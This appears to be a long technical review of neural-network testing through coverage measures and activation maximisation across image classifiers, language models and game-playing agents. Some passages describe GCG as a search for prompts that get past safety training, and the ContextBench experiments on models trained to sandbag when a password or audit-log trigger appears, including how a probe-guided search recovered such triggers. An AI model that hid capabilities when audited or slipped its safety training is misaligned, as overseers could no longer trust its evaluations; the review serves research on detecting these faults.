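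Kim and colleagues accept this use of Neural Coverage and call the mutation experiment properly designed, but they object to using the measure to judge whether a test set is adequate. When they shuffled the same test images 20 times, the score varied by up to 10.4%, because the order determines which images the program ignores. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, so the score mostly reflected that layer, although it was intended to reflect every layer. They recommend reporting each layer separately, although this may make it impossible to rank two test sets if each does better on a different layer.

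### Targeting units linked to past errors

Another response is to stop treating all units as equally worth activating. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models*, borrow a method that programmers use to locate bugs. If a line of code runs often in failed tests and rarely in successful ones, it is a natural place to look. Their tool, SUNTest, applies the same reasoning to units:

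1. Set an activation threshold for each unit from the distribution of its outputs.
2. Run the training examples and count how often each unit is active or inactive when the network is right and when it is wrong.
3. Turn the counts into a suspicion score.
4. Mutate images, favouring those that increase the activations of suspicious units and those that differ from earlier tests.
5. Choose mutations that have recently produced new kinds of error, and retrain the network on the results.

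One of the established formulas for suspicion, called Ochiai, is

$$\frac{a_f}{\sqrt{(a_f + i_f)(a_f + a_s)}},$$

where $a_f$ and $i_f$ are the numbers of wrong answers with the unit active and inactive, and $a_s$ is the number of right answers with it active. Suppose a network gets 10 of 1,000 examples wrong. A unit that is active on 8 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones scores 0.26. A unit that is always active scores only 0.10, although it was active for every error. Neuron coverage would count both units as reached and treat them alike.

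Guo, Tao and colleagues tested SUNTest on eight networks and four datasets. It found up to 310.5 more errors than existing tools, and between 29.2 and 80.9 more types of error. Retraining on SUNTest's images improved accuracy by up to 8.04% more on average than retraining on the other tools' images.

Targeting suspicious units accounts for only part of these gains, and the results do not show how large a part. SUNTest also rewards diversity and adapts its mutations, and Guo, Tao and colleagues report that all three components contribute. The suspicion score also measures only correlation with errors. A unit may be active during errors because it responds to blurred or cluttered images, which are hard for the whole network, even if nothing is wrong with its weights.

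Lee and colleagues came closer to testing this directly when they compared ADAPT with other selection rules, and the choice of units made a large difference. Like the SUNTest results, this supports activating particular units, which is a narrower claim than that a test set should activate as many as possible.

### What counts as a fault

Nearly all these studies measure faults by counting adversarial examples or other altered images that change a network's answer. Kim and colleagues point out that developers also count mistakes in the training code and badly chosen training settings as faults. They stress that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, in networks as in ordinary software. One test can trigger a bug while executing very little code, and a large suite of routine tests can execute most of the code without triggering any bug. A test set of only adversarial examples could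 reveal many errors and still leave ordinary inputs untested.

This matters most when coverage is used to judge whether the tests are adequate. As with code, low coverage is useful for showing what the tests have missed, but high coverage is poor evidence that few errors remain, because attacks easily succeed on networks whose coverage is already high.

Planting faults deliberately can broaden the evidence. Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of photograph classifiers by introducing typical developer mistakes, then counted how many each test set exposed. The ordinary test images exposed 44, and the same images exposed 46 after an attack had altered them without changing the original network's answers. The difference is too small to say which set is better, but the result counts against Yuan and colleagues' assumption that such altered images make a weaker test set.

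In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues still list the connection between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. Kim and colleagues (2026) note that the field lacks a comprehensive collection of real faults for comparing measures. Until one exists, they recommend using planted faults and sequences of test sets that each add new tests to the previous set. A useful measure should then rise with the number of faults the tests expose.

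## How does the method work on language models?

Gradient ascent changes an input by small amounts, which isn't possible with text. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. A gradient step can change those numbers slightly, but the new list almost never matches any token's embedding.

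### Why the nearest word may not work

A tester could run gradient ascent on the embeddings anyway and then replace each result with the token whose embedding is closest. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, warn that the replacement can leave the activation low. The four-unit network shows how this happens. There, A is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, B is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ and C's pre-activation is A + B − 0.6. Suppose the two inputs are now the embedding of a single word, and the vocabulary has three words:

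| Word | Embedding | Pre-activation of C |
|---|---|---|
| tea | (0.9, 0.95) | −0.25 |
| milk | (0.8, 0.25) | −0.05 |
| salt | (0.65, 0) | 0.05 |

Gradient ascent from "milk" ends at (1, 0), where C is 0.4. The nearest word to that point is "milk" again, which leaves C inactive. "Salt" is slightly farther away but activates C.

The alternative is to search among real tokens and use the gradient only to decide which ones to try. If $E_i$ is the embedding of the current token, $E_j$ that of a possible replacement and $g$ the gradient with respect to the embedding, then

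$$h(j) \approx h(i) + (E_j - E_i) \cdot g.$$

One backward pass through the network gives $g$, and with it an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers call this the one-hot gradient because programs compute it by representing each token as a vector with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else.

When the current word is "milk", the gradient of C's pre-activation is (1, −1). The formula predicts that "salt" will raise the pre-activation by 0.1, which is exactly right. When the current word is "tea", only B is active and the gradient is (1, 1). The formula predicts that "salt" will lower the pre-activation by 1.2, so it ranks "salt" last of the three words, even though "salt" is the only one that works. The estimate is good enough to draw up a shortlist, but the search still has to run the network on the candidates.

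### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Zou and colleagues introduced a search of this kind in 2023 to find prompts that get past a model's safety training. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), repeatedly replaces one token with the best of a set of shortlisted candidates. Prompts optimised only for activation are gibberish, much as unconstrained images are static. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), by Thompson and colleagues, therefore adds a regulariser that penalises improbable text:

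$$L_\lambda(t) = h(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(-\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\big).$$

Here $t$ is a prompt of $n$ tokens, $h(t)$ is the target's activation, and $p$ is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The prompt's cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so lower values mean more predictable text. Cross-entropy averages 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, for 12-token excerpts from the Pile, a large collection of text. Thompson and colleagues accept prompts below about 6 as comparable to ordinary text.

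The best value of $\lambda$ differs from one target to the next, so EPO uses several at once. In the original experiments it worked as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each, and eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient of the whole objective to shortlist 512 tokens for every position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a token from the shortlist.
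4. Run the model on all 256 variants to find their activations and cross-entropies.
5. For each value of $\lambda$, keep the variant with the highest score.

EPO repeats steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds, testing 76,800 variants in about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt, which helps it escape local maxima.

The choice of $\lambda$ makes a large difference. Of the prompts that Thompson and colleagues list for a neuron in layer 27 of the language model Pythia-12B, these have the highest scores:

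| λ | Best prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.59 | 7.35 | 3.85 |
| 1 | wont win it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.66 | 3.64 | −0.98 |
| 10 | wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.27 | 3.37 | −31.38 |

Another prompt on the list is the same as the last one except that it ends in a full stop instead of "m". Its activation is −0.11 (units in this model can go slightly below zero), so a single swap can be enough to activate a neuron.

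Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron in layer 10 more closely. Phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo" activate it. EPO also found misspellings such as "exmaple", and combinations such as "ie example" that people would hardly ever write. But across 60 runs from different random prompts, the highest activation in each run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. A tester who set a threshold of 5 and ran the search only once could have wrongly recorded the neuron as unreachable.

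Such failures happen partly because EPO changes one token at a time. If a word has two tokens, replacing either one alone produces a non-word, which lowers fluency and may not raise the activation. The search then rejects both swaps, even if making them together would improve the prompt.

Ordinary text can also be a good source of activating inputs. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile, using random directions in seven layers as targets. EPO reached higher values when they allowed any prompt, but the scan did slightly better when they excluded prompts with a cross-entropy of 6 or more. A scan can also cover thousands of targets at once, whereas EPO needs a new search for each. A tester with many units to reach would benefit from scanning first and optimising only for the units the scan did not reach.

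### Neurons or learned features?

EPO can maximise anything that has a gradient with respect to the tokens, so the tester has to choose a target. For several years, most researchers thought single neurons were a poor choice. Anthropic (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

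If that is right, a prompt that activates a neuron may exercise only one of its several functions, yet coverage would still count the neuron as tested. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these functions by re-expressing a layer's activations as features. Each feature ideally represents one concept, and EPO can target it just as it targets a neuron.

Work published in autumn 2026 has weakened the case that neurons mix unrelated meanings. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that grow from one meaning into neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters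 "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, Goodfire, still describes some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

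Working outside Goodfire, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, done for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

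Despite that result, a neuron can have more than one use. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Its output means the same thing in both cases, but a prompt about the Gospel would reach the neuron without testing how the model handles the program.

Mixing is less of a problem when searching for strong activations than when counting coverage with a threshold near zero. Thompson and colleagues found that many kinds of prompt gave their "example" neuron activations of up to 5, but almost only example-related phrases pushed it higher. Tigges and colleagues found that they could describe strong activations more precisely than weak ones. Some neurons are exceptions, such as one in layer 3 of Pythia-12B that responded to list numbers, words for components and the word "depending" even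 at its highest activations.

Neurons are already part of the model, so the tester doesn't have to train an autoencoder or worry about what it has missed. But a large model uses many neurons at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each one needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. These tests do not address the 90% figure, but they suggest that activating one chosen neuron exercises only a tiny part of what a large model does with a prompt.

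### Reaching 205 chosen features

The largest published test of EPO, in *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), used 205 autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some respond to a single punctuation mark and others to a whole passage in German. A prompt counted only if its cross-entropy was between 3 and 9, because very low values often come from repeating a word and very high ones from gibberish. In a separate check, five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences, and their ratings correlated strongly with cross-entropy (rank correlation 0.94).

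Graham and colleagues also built two variants of EPO that can change several tokens together:

- **EPO-Assist** shows the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and asks for more natural versions.
- **EPO-Inpainting** works every 15 rounds. It keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the target most, plus a random selection of the others, and a second language model fills in the gaps.

Within the fluency band, EPO-Inpainting produced a higher activation than the strongest known examples from a large body of text on 96.9% of features. For the 102 Gemma features, the 95% confidence interval is 92.9% to 100%. GPT-4o on its own exceeded the examples' activation on only 17.3% of features, although it was given the examples and a description of each feature.

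Ordinary EPO accounts for most of this success, since it already beat the examples on about 95% of features. EPO-Inpainting did better than ordinary EPO on 60% of features and worse on 37%.

The upper limit of 9 on cross-entropy is loose. One of Thompson and colleagues' prompts, "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA", has a cross-entropy of 8.97 and would fall just under it, although values differ somewhat between models. The looser limit may partly explain why EPO beat ordinary text here but not in the earlier comparison, where the limit was 6.

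Some of the prompts showed that a feature had been misunderstood. The known examples for one feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. A tester who relied on the known examples would have missed those inputs.

However, Graham and colleagues found that EPO often gets stuck. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), unrelated to the image-testing tool of the same name, addresses this problem. It builds starting prompts by adding likely tokens one at a time and keeping the prompts that produce the highest activation, then improves them by swapping tokens. It also keeps several groups of prompts separate, so that one early success can't displace all the others. On features from Gemma 2 2B, it consistently outperformed GCG, EPO and a gradient-free search.

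Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a description of each. A model could use these descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. GPT-4o's poor result in ContextBench may therefore have had much to do with the descriptions used there, some of which were misleading.

### Finding a hidden trigger

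A high activation does not by itself demonstrate a fault. ContextBench also has tasks where the fault is known and the search must find its cause. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, a behaviour called sandbagging. The known answers to these questions serve as the oracle. For three of the models, the trigger was a password: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower".

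The search had no information about which neurons or features the password affects, so EPO maximised the output units for wrong answers instead. It recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases, compared with 2.5% for GCG. Neither method recovered the passwords of two or three tokens. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any reward until the whole phrase is present. If "blooming" has no effect without "flower", adding it doesn't improve the score that guides the search, just as gradient ascent has no direction to follow when a ReLU unit is inactive.

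Some prompts produced wrong answers without the trigger. One had a new question inserted before the original, and another included an instruction to name an alphabet and all its letters. An oracle that checks only the answer to the original question would report these as faults, although the model had followed a different instruction. In a related task, the search had to edit a story so that a particular word became the likely continuation. In 8 of 20 stories that Graham and colleagues checked, EPO inserted the word itself.

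In another model, the trigger was any system log indicating that the model was being audited. EPO's prompts never resembled the real triggers closely enough. When a generated prompt was mixed with three genuine logs, GPT-4o picked it out every time. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe on known examples to detect the audit trigger, and ran EPO to maximise activation along the probe's direction instead. The new prompts were much closer to the trigger and made the model sandbag in nearly 100% of cases.

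The first result measures resemblance to the trigger, while the second measures whether the behaviour occurs. But both used the same search procedure, so the improvement came from changing the target. Wrong answers are the last effect of a trigger and have many other causes. The probe measures whether the model has detected an audit, so the search can increase that signal before the answers change.

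The probe also required examples of the trigger, which a tester looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have. The near-perfect result therefore shows that EPO can produce a triggering prompt when given the right target, but not that it can discover an unsuspected trigger.

Examples of the behaviour are easier to get than examples of its trigger. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent for Interpretable Persona Control*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) built a target direction from such examples. They averaged a model's activations on text that shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and subtracted the average on text that doesn't. They then used EPO to find prompts that move the model away from this direction. On a sycophancy test where lower is better, the prompts scored 49.90%, compared with 79.24%. The most effective prompts were often fragmented or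 incoherent, though starting from a short natural phrase made them more fluent. These experiments suppress a known trait, so they don't show whether such a direction could be used to find a hidden trigger.

A tester can choose target neurons even without examples. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen without labelled data detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had hidden. Neurons that stand out in such a comparison would be sensible targets for EPO, because they may respond to part of a trigger before the model's answers change.

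## What happened when the method was tried on reinforcement-learning policies?

The methods that work on photograph classifiers mostly failed on agents that play video games from the screen. These agents ought to be easier targets than language models, because pixels, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts. Their networks also usually resemble small image classifiers, with a few convolutional layers and one output unit per action. Researchers have offered several explanations for the failures.

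### Maximising the value of an action

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) worked with agents that play Atari games. One agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which outputs a Q-value for each action. The researchers searched for a screen that maximised one of these outputs. The search raised the output, but the resulting image looked nothing like the game. They then tried the usual remedies for noise, which were a total variation penalty, blurring, and random jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping, but the images were no better.

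The evidence is a side-by-side comparison of pictures, with no measure of how much each image differed from a real frame. The targets were also all output units, so the failure is only indirect evidence about hidden units, which testers usually want to reach.

### Hidden units in the Atari Zoo

*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) used activation maximisation on reinforcement-learning agents before Rupprecht and colleagues, who wrote that they could find no earlier attempt. The 2018 paper released agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 Atari games, along with software for studying them. It applied activation maximisation to only two of the seven, DQN and a more sophisticated variant called Rainbow, so its results can't show how training algorithms differ in general.

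They started from four frames of random noise, because these agents receive the four most recent frames at once. For most images they used only jitter. For some they added total variation and a penalty that pushes irrelevant pixels to zero. Many of the examples come from Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and has to surface for oxygen:

| Target | Game | What the optimised images showed |
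|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | Seaquest | Patterns like those of edge detectors |
| Third convolutional layer | Seaquest | Types of object, combinations of objects, blinking |
| Third convolutional layer | Pong | Vertical lines and small ball-like shapes |
| First fully connected layer | Freeway | Traffic lanes, for one of the Rainbow units shown |
| Output layer, Rainbow | Seaquest | The submarine's position and the seabed |
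| Output layer, DQN | Seaquest | Nothing interpretable |

The last row agrees with what Rupprecht and colleagues found. Rainbow's output units represent the probabilities of different returns, while each of DQN's represents the predicted return for one action. The unit in the table stands for a low return. Some of the trouble with DQN may therefore come from choosing Q-values as the target.

Such and colleagues also searched recorded play for the patch of screen that activated each unit most. The optimised image for one Rainbow unit contained objects that blink between frames, and the patches showed that the unit responded most when the submarine was blinking and about to explode from lack of oxygen. Another unit's optimised image was hard to interpret, but the patches showed that it responded most when the submarine was near the surface. In both cases, much of the explanation came from the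 real frames. The researchers tuned some of the regularisers by hand to get better images, and they call the results initial.

### Searching only among frames a generator can draw

Such and colleagues suggested constraining the search with a generative model of Atari frames. Rupprecht and colleagues built one based on a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a frame into a latent vector and a decoder turns the vector back into a frame. They trained it on 10,000 frames recorded while the agent played, with one action in ten chosen at random. Training took about four hours on one graphics processor and did not change the agent.

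An ordinary autoencoder blurs small details, and in Pong the most important detail is a tiny ball. Suppose the ball covers four of the screen's 7,056 pixels. Those pixels make up only 0.06% of the weight in an ordinary reconstruction error, so leaving the ball out barely increases the error. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore weighted each pixel by how strongly it affects the agent's output. If the four pixels account for 20% of the agent's gradient, they get 20% of the weight, about 350 times as much as before.

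With $s$ for a real frame, $\hat{s}$ for its reconstruction and $A$ for the agent's outputs, the generator's training minimises

$$\sum_i w_i(\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2 \;+\; \eta\,\|A(s) - A(\hat{s})\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The weights $w_i$ are the sizes of the gradient at each pixel, scaled to add up to 1. The second term penalises the generator when the agent responds differently to the real frame and its reconstruction. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random vector drawn from it is a reasonable place to start a search.

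To check the generator, Rupprecht and colleagues let the agent play while seeing only reconstructions. A perfect generator would leave its score unchanged. These are average scores over 20 runs:

| What the agent sees | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Reconstructions, full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |
| Reconstructions, pixel weighting only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
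| Reconstructions, ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |

The full method restored the original performance in Pong and Atlantis. In Q*bert the agent scored less than half its usual total, so the reconstructions must lack something it needs. A poor response to a generated Q*bert frame could therefore easily be caused by the generator rather than the agent. Even the Pong result was measured only on reconstructions of real frames. It may not hold for frames generated from optimised latent vectors, which may lie in a region that few real frames map to.

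### Objectives for good, bad and critical states

Once the generator is ready, the search changes only the latent vector, with a regulariser that keeps it near the distribution used in training. The tester can maximise one action's Q-value, such as the value of braking, or combine the Q-values of all actions. Rupprecht and colleagues use a smooth version of the maximum:

$$M(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}, \qquad m(q) = -M(-q),$$

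where $q$ is the list of Q-values. $M$ is close to the highest Q-value and $m$ is close to the lowest, and a larger $\beta$ brings them closer. Three objectives follow:

- **Low-value states:** minimise $M$, so that even the best action has a poor predicted return.
- **High-value states:** maximise $m$, so that even the worst action has a good one.
- **Critical states:** maximise $M - m$, so that one action is much better than another.

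If an agent has Q-values of 2, 1 and −3 and $\beta = 1$, the smooth maximum $M$ is 1.71 and the smooth minimum $m$ is −2.90, so the state's critical score is 4.60. With the smooth maximum, every action contributes to the gradient that the search follows, whereas with an exact maximum only the best action would.

In Name This Game, where a diver needs air, the critical states showed the diver close to the air pipe. In Kung Fu Master, they showed enemies closing in from both sides while the player's health was low. Images for an agent trained with ACKTR, a different algorithm, were almost identical in quality to those for DQN.

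### The flaws that generated frames revealed

When Rupprecht and colleagues maximised the Q-value of each action in Seaquest, many of the frames showed a nearly empty oxygen meter. Going up is the only sensible action when oxygen is that low, but such frames appeared for every other action too. They suspected that the agent had not learned to surface in time. They watched it play several games and found that suffocation was its main cause of death, ahead of collisions.

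Such and colleagues noticed the same kind of flaw in other Seaquest agents without optimising anything. In their videos, every agent from three of the seven algorithms dived to the bottom and shot fish until the oxygen ran out. Rupprecht and colleagues accept that someone could have found their agent's flaw by going through the 10,000 training frames, but they argue that a handful of generated frames takes much less time to review.

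Another experiment used agents trained to drive quickly through a simulated town without hitting pedestrians. Frames optimised to make the agents brake usually contained cars or people, but one showed an empty road, which exposed a habit of braking for no reason.

Another driving agent had trained only among careful pedestrians, who crossed at traffic lights or when no car was coming. Frames optimised for a low predicted return showed traffic lights, other cars and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers inferred that the agent had not learned how bad hitting a pedestrian would be, so they moved it to a town where people crossed while looking at their phones, and it ran them over.

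Testing in the second town proved that the agent was dangerous. The missing frames were a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of a fault, because a generator that learned from careful pedestrians may be unable to generate an image of someone stepping in front of the car, whatever the agent would predict. The pixel weighting makes this worse, because if an agent wrongly ignores pedestrians, their pixels get little weight and the generator may leave out the objects that a tester needs to see.

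The generator does more than copy its training data. In 73% of generated samples, more than a fifth of the pixels differed clearly from the closest training frame. But a frame can also differ from the training data because the game could never display it.

The method produced reasonable images for Montezuma's Revenge, a game that the DQN had failed to learn, so realistic frames are not evidence that the agent has learned anything. The realism must have come from the generator. Fel and colleagues raised the same problem with generative models for photographs.

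*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) uses a generative model to look for the smallest change to an Atari frame that makes the agent choose a different action, such as moving right instead of firing. A person can then compare the two frames, which is easier than interpreting a generated frame alone.

### CoinRun and the diversity hypothesis

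In 2020, researchers at OpenAI tried activation maximisation on an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game in which a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. A program generates each level at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few levels. The researchers' agent failed only about one level in 200.

For units in the first layer, the optimised images were comparable to those from a photograph classifier. For deeper units, they were featureless clouds of colour. The team tried more and less jitter, penalised extreme colours, and maximised combinations of units instead of single ones. They also retrained the agent on randomly generated characters and objects, added noise to its screens, and briefly tried adversarial training. None of this noticeably improved the images.

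The researchers instead passed a few thousand frames from play through the network and used non-negative matrix factorisation, which expresses a layer's activations as sums of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern defines a direction in the layer, and for each direction they displayed the screen patches that activated it most strongly. They found directions for coins, buzzsaws, enemies and platform edges in the third of the five convolutional layers.

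To check the labels, the researchers edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received the buzzsaw direction. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies hardly changed. The original agent lost 32.2% of levels to buzzsaws when they were made invisible, so the edited network could still detect some buzzsaws without that direction.

The team found interpretable directions only when the agent had trained on many random levels. An agent that sees only a few levels can succeed by memorising details of the background. The clearest directions were in a layer that detects objects, whose arrangement CoinRun varies from level to level. These results suggested the diversity hypothesis: networks usually develop features that people can understand if and only if the training data vary enough at the relevant level of abstraction.

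To test the hypothesis, the team trained two agents for each of seven numbers of levels, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's features made sense. Averaging their figures gives:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
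| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The interpretability judgements were rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other called 8.75% interpretable. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The team describes the hypothesis as highly unproven.

### Were the features too simple?

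Rupprecht and colleagues' explanation is that the features in a game-playing network are not complex enough to produce a meaningful image. Even so, some of these networks can tell objects apart. The buzzsaw direction in CoinRun detected a particular object and affected play, and Such and colleagues found a unit in one Seaquest agent that tracked the submarine.

A more plausible version is that the network learned shortcuts for detecting objects. A photograph classifier has to recognise dogs in every pose and light, but a buzzsaw in CoinRun always looks much the same, so a few pixels in the right arrangement are enough to identify it. The OpenAI team thinks their agent relied on such shortcuts, which work on game screens but behave unpredictably on other images. An optimiser could then activate a "buzzsaw" unit strongly without drawing anything like a buzzsaw.

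Such and colleagues sometimes found edge detectors in the first layers of Atari agents, but these were never as crisp as those in photograph classifiers. They suggest the games' simpler graphics may be the reason. In one CoinRun frame, ten combinations of screen position and feature accounted for over 80% of the measured influence on the predicted return.

Network design may matter as well as the game. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) compares two designs, Impala and Impoola, by computing the gradient of the policy's output with respect to each pixel. In the game Starpilot, Impoola's gradient fell mainly on the player's ship, nearby enemies and projectiles, and became more concentrated as the screen's resolution increased, while Impala's stayed diffuse. Running activation maximisation on both designs in the same game would be a useful test of the shortcut explanation.

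### Were the training environments too uniform?

The CoinRun table is good evidence that training on varied levels is associated with interpretable features, at least when people look for them in real frames. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found features for walls and pathways in an agent trained on randomly generated mazes. This is consistent with the diversity hypothesis, but an agent trained on a single maze would have tested it better.

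Uniformity is a less convincing explanation for the failure of pixel optimisation. The clouds of colour came from an agent trained on a huge variety of levels, and retraining it with varied graphics did not help. The OpenAI team responded that diversity may have to be measured against what the task requires. If a shortcut still solves the game when the graphics vary, the network can keep using it. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because any failure can be blamed on the wrong kind of diversity.

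An agent's learning method, as well as its environment, seems to affect what it responds to. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five CoinRun agents by mapping which parts of the screen influence them. DQN's maps were narrower and changed less during play than those of agents rewarded for exploring unfamiliar states.

### Was the search too unconstrained?

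Rupprecht and colleagues also blame the search itself, because it starts from noise and allows any pixel values, so it can produce images far from those in the game. Their generator did produce readable frames, but Montezuma's Revenge shows that it would have done so whatever was wrong with the original search.

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives clearer evidence that unnatural optima also occur when actions are optimised instead of images. It compares ways of using a network's gradient to find actions with high Q-values. The gradient that raised the Q-value most led to actions farthest from any in the training data, and an agent that used it performed poorly. The high Q-values were mostly errors that the optimiser had exploited.

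A tighter constraint on the inputs may still not make the results interpretable. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, describes a generator that produces whole sequences of CoinRun play instead of single frames. When the researchers optimised sequences to activate single units in the agent's memory, they couldn't tell what most of the units encoded. Sequences optimised for groups of units that tend to fire together looked more meaningful. The draft has a placeholder where it should name what those groups represent, so this is only weak evidence that the choice of target matters even when the generator is good.

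Slides from what appears to be the same project, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues' *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, describe a difficulty that image classifiers don't have. A single optimised frame contains none of the agent's history, but an agent may use memory to coordinate its actions over time. Part of that memory may be in the environment. If an agent switches on a light, for example, it can later tell from the lit room that it has done so.

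### Could reinforcement learning itself damage the gradient?

Most comparisons between game agents and photograph classifiers change the images, the task and the training method at once. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) changed only the training method in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, treating each label as an action and giving a reward of 1 for the correct label, and compared them with ordinary classifiers of the same design.

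A six-layer network that classified small photographs had 5% accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack after ordinary training and 56% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only 2 to 3 percentage points. The gradients with respect to the input were smaller after reinforcement learning and their directions less stable, so each step of the attack achieved less. Adversarial images made for an ordinary classifier also fooled the classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, which shows that the weaknesses were still there.

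This could make units harder to reach in a policy, and a tester could respond by optimising inputs on a similar network trained in the ordinary way. Unreliable gradients don't explain the Atari result well, because they should stop the search from raising its target, and Rupprecht and colleagues' search did raise the output. It failed because the image was unlike the game. Also, Zou and colleagues used policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, whereas DQN learns to predict returns.

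The best-supported explanation is that units rely on shortcuts and the search is unconstrained. A unit can rely on a few pixels because they identify an object in every frame the game displays, so an optimiser that isn't restricted to such frames can strongly activate the unit without drawing the object. One test would be to train the same network to label objects in the same game frames, then compare its optimised images with the agent's. If both produced clouds of colour, reinforcement learning would not be the cause.

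### What researchers do with newer agents

No one seems to have published a repeat of the pixel experiments on an agent from 2025 or 2026. Recent work on policies mostly starts from states that the agent has encountered. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent that plays Crafter, a survival game, by changing one thing in a state and recording how the predicted return changed. They found that the network relied heavily on the inventory of tools and materials as a measure of progress, and that the predicted value of food and water depended on how much the agent needed them. Such an edit has a clear meaning, but an optimiser can find states that nobody thought to try.

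*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a policy for robots that follow written instructions, and looks for features that accompany failure. These features would be natural targets for activation maximisation, because the choice of target mattered so much in the earlier experiments.

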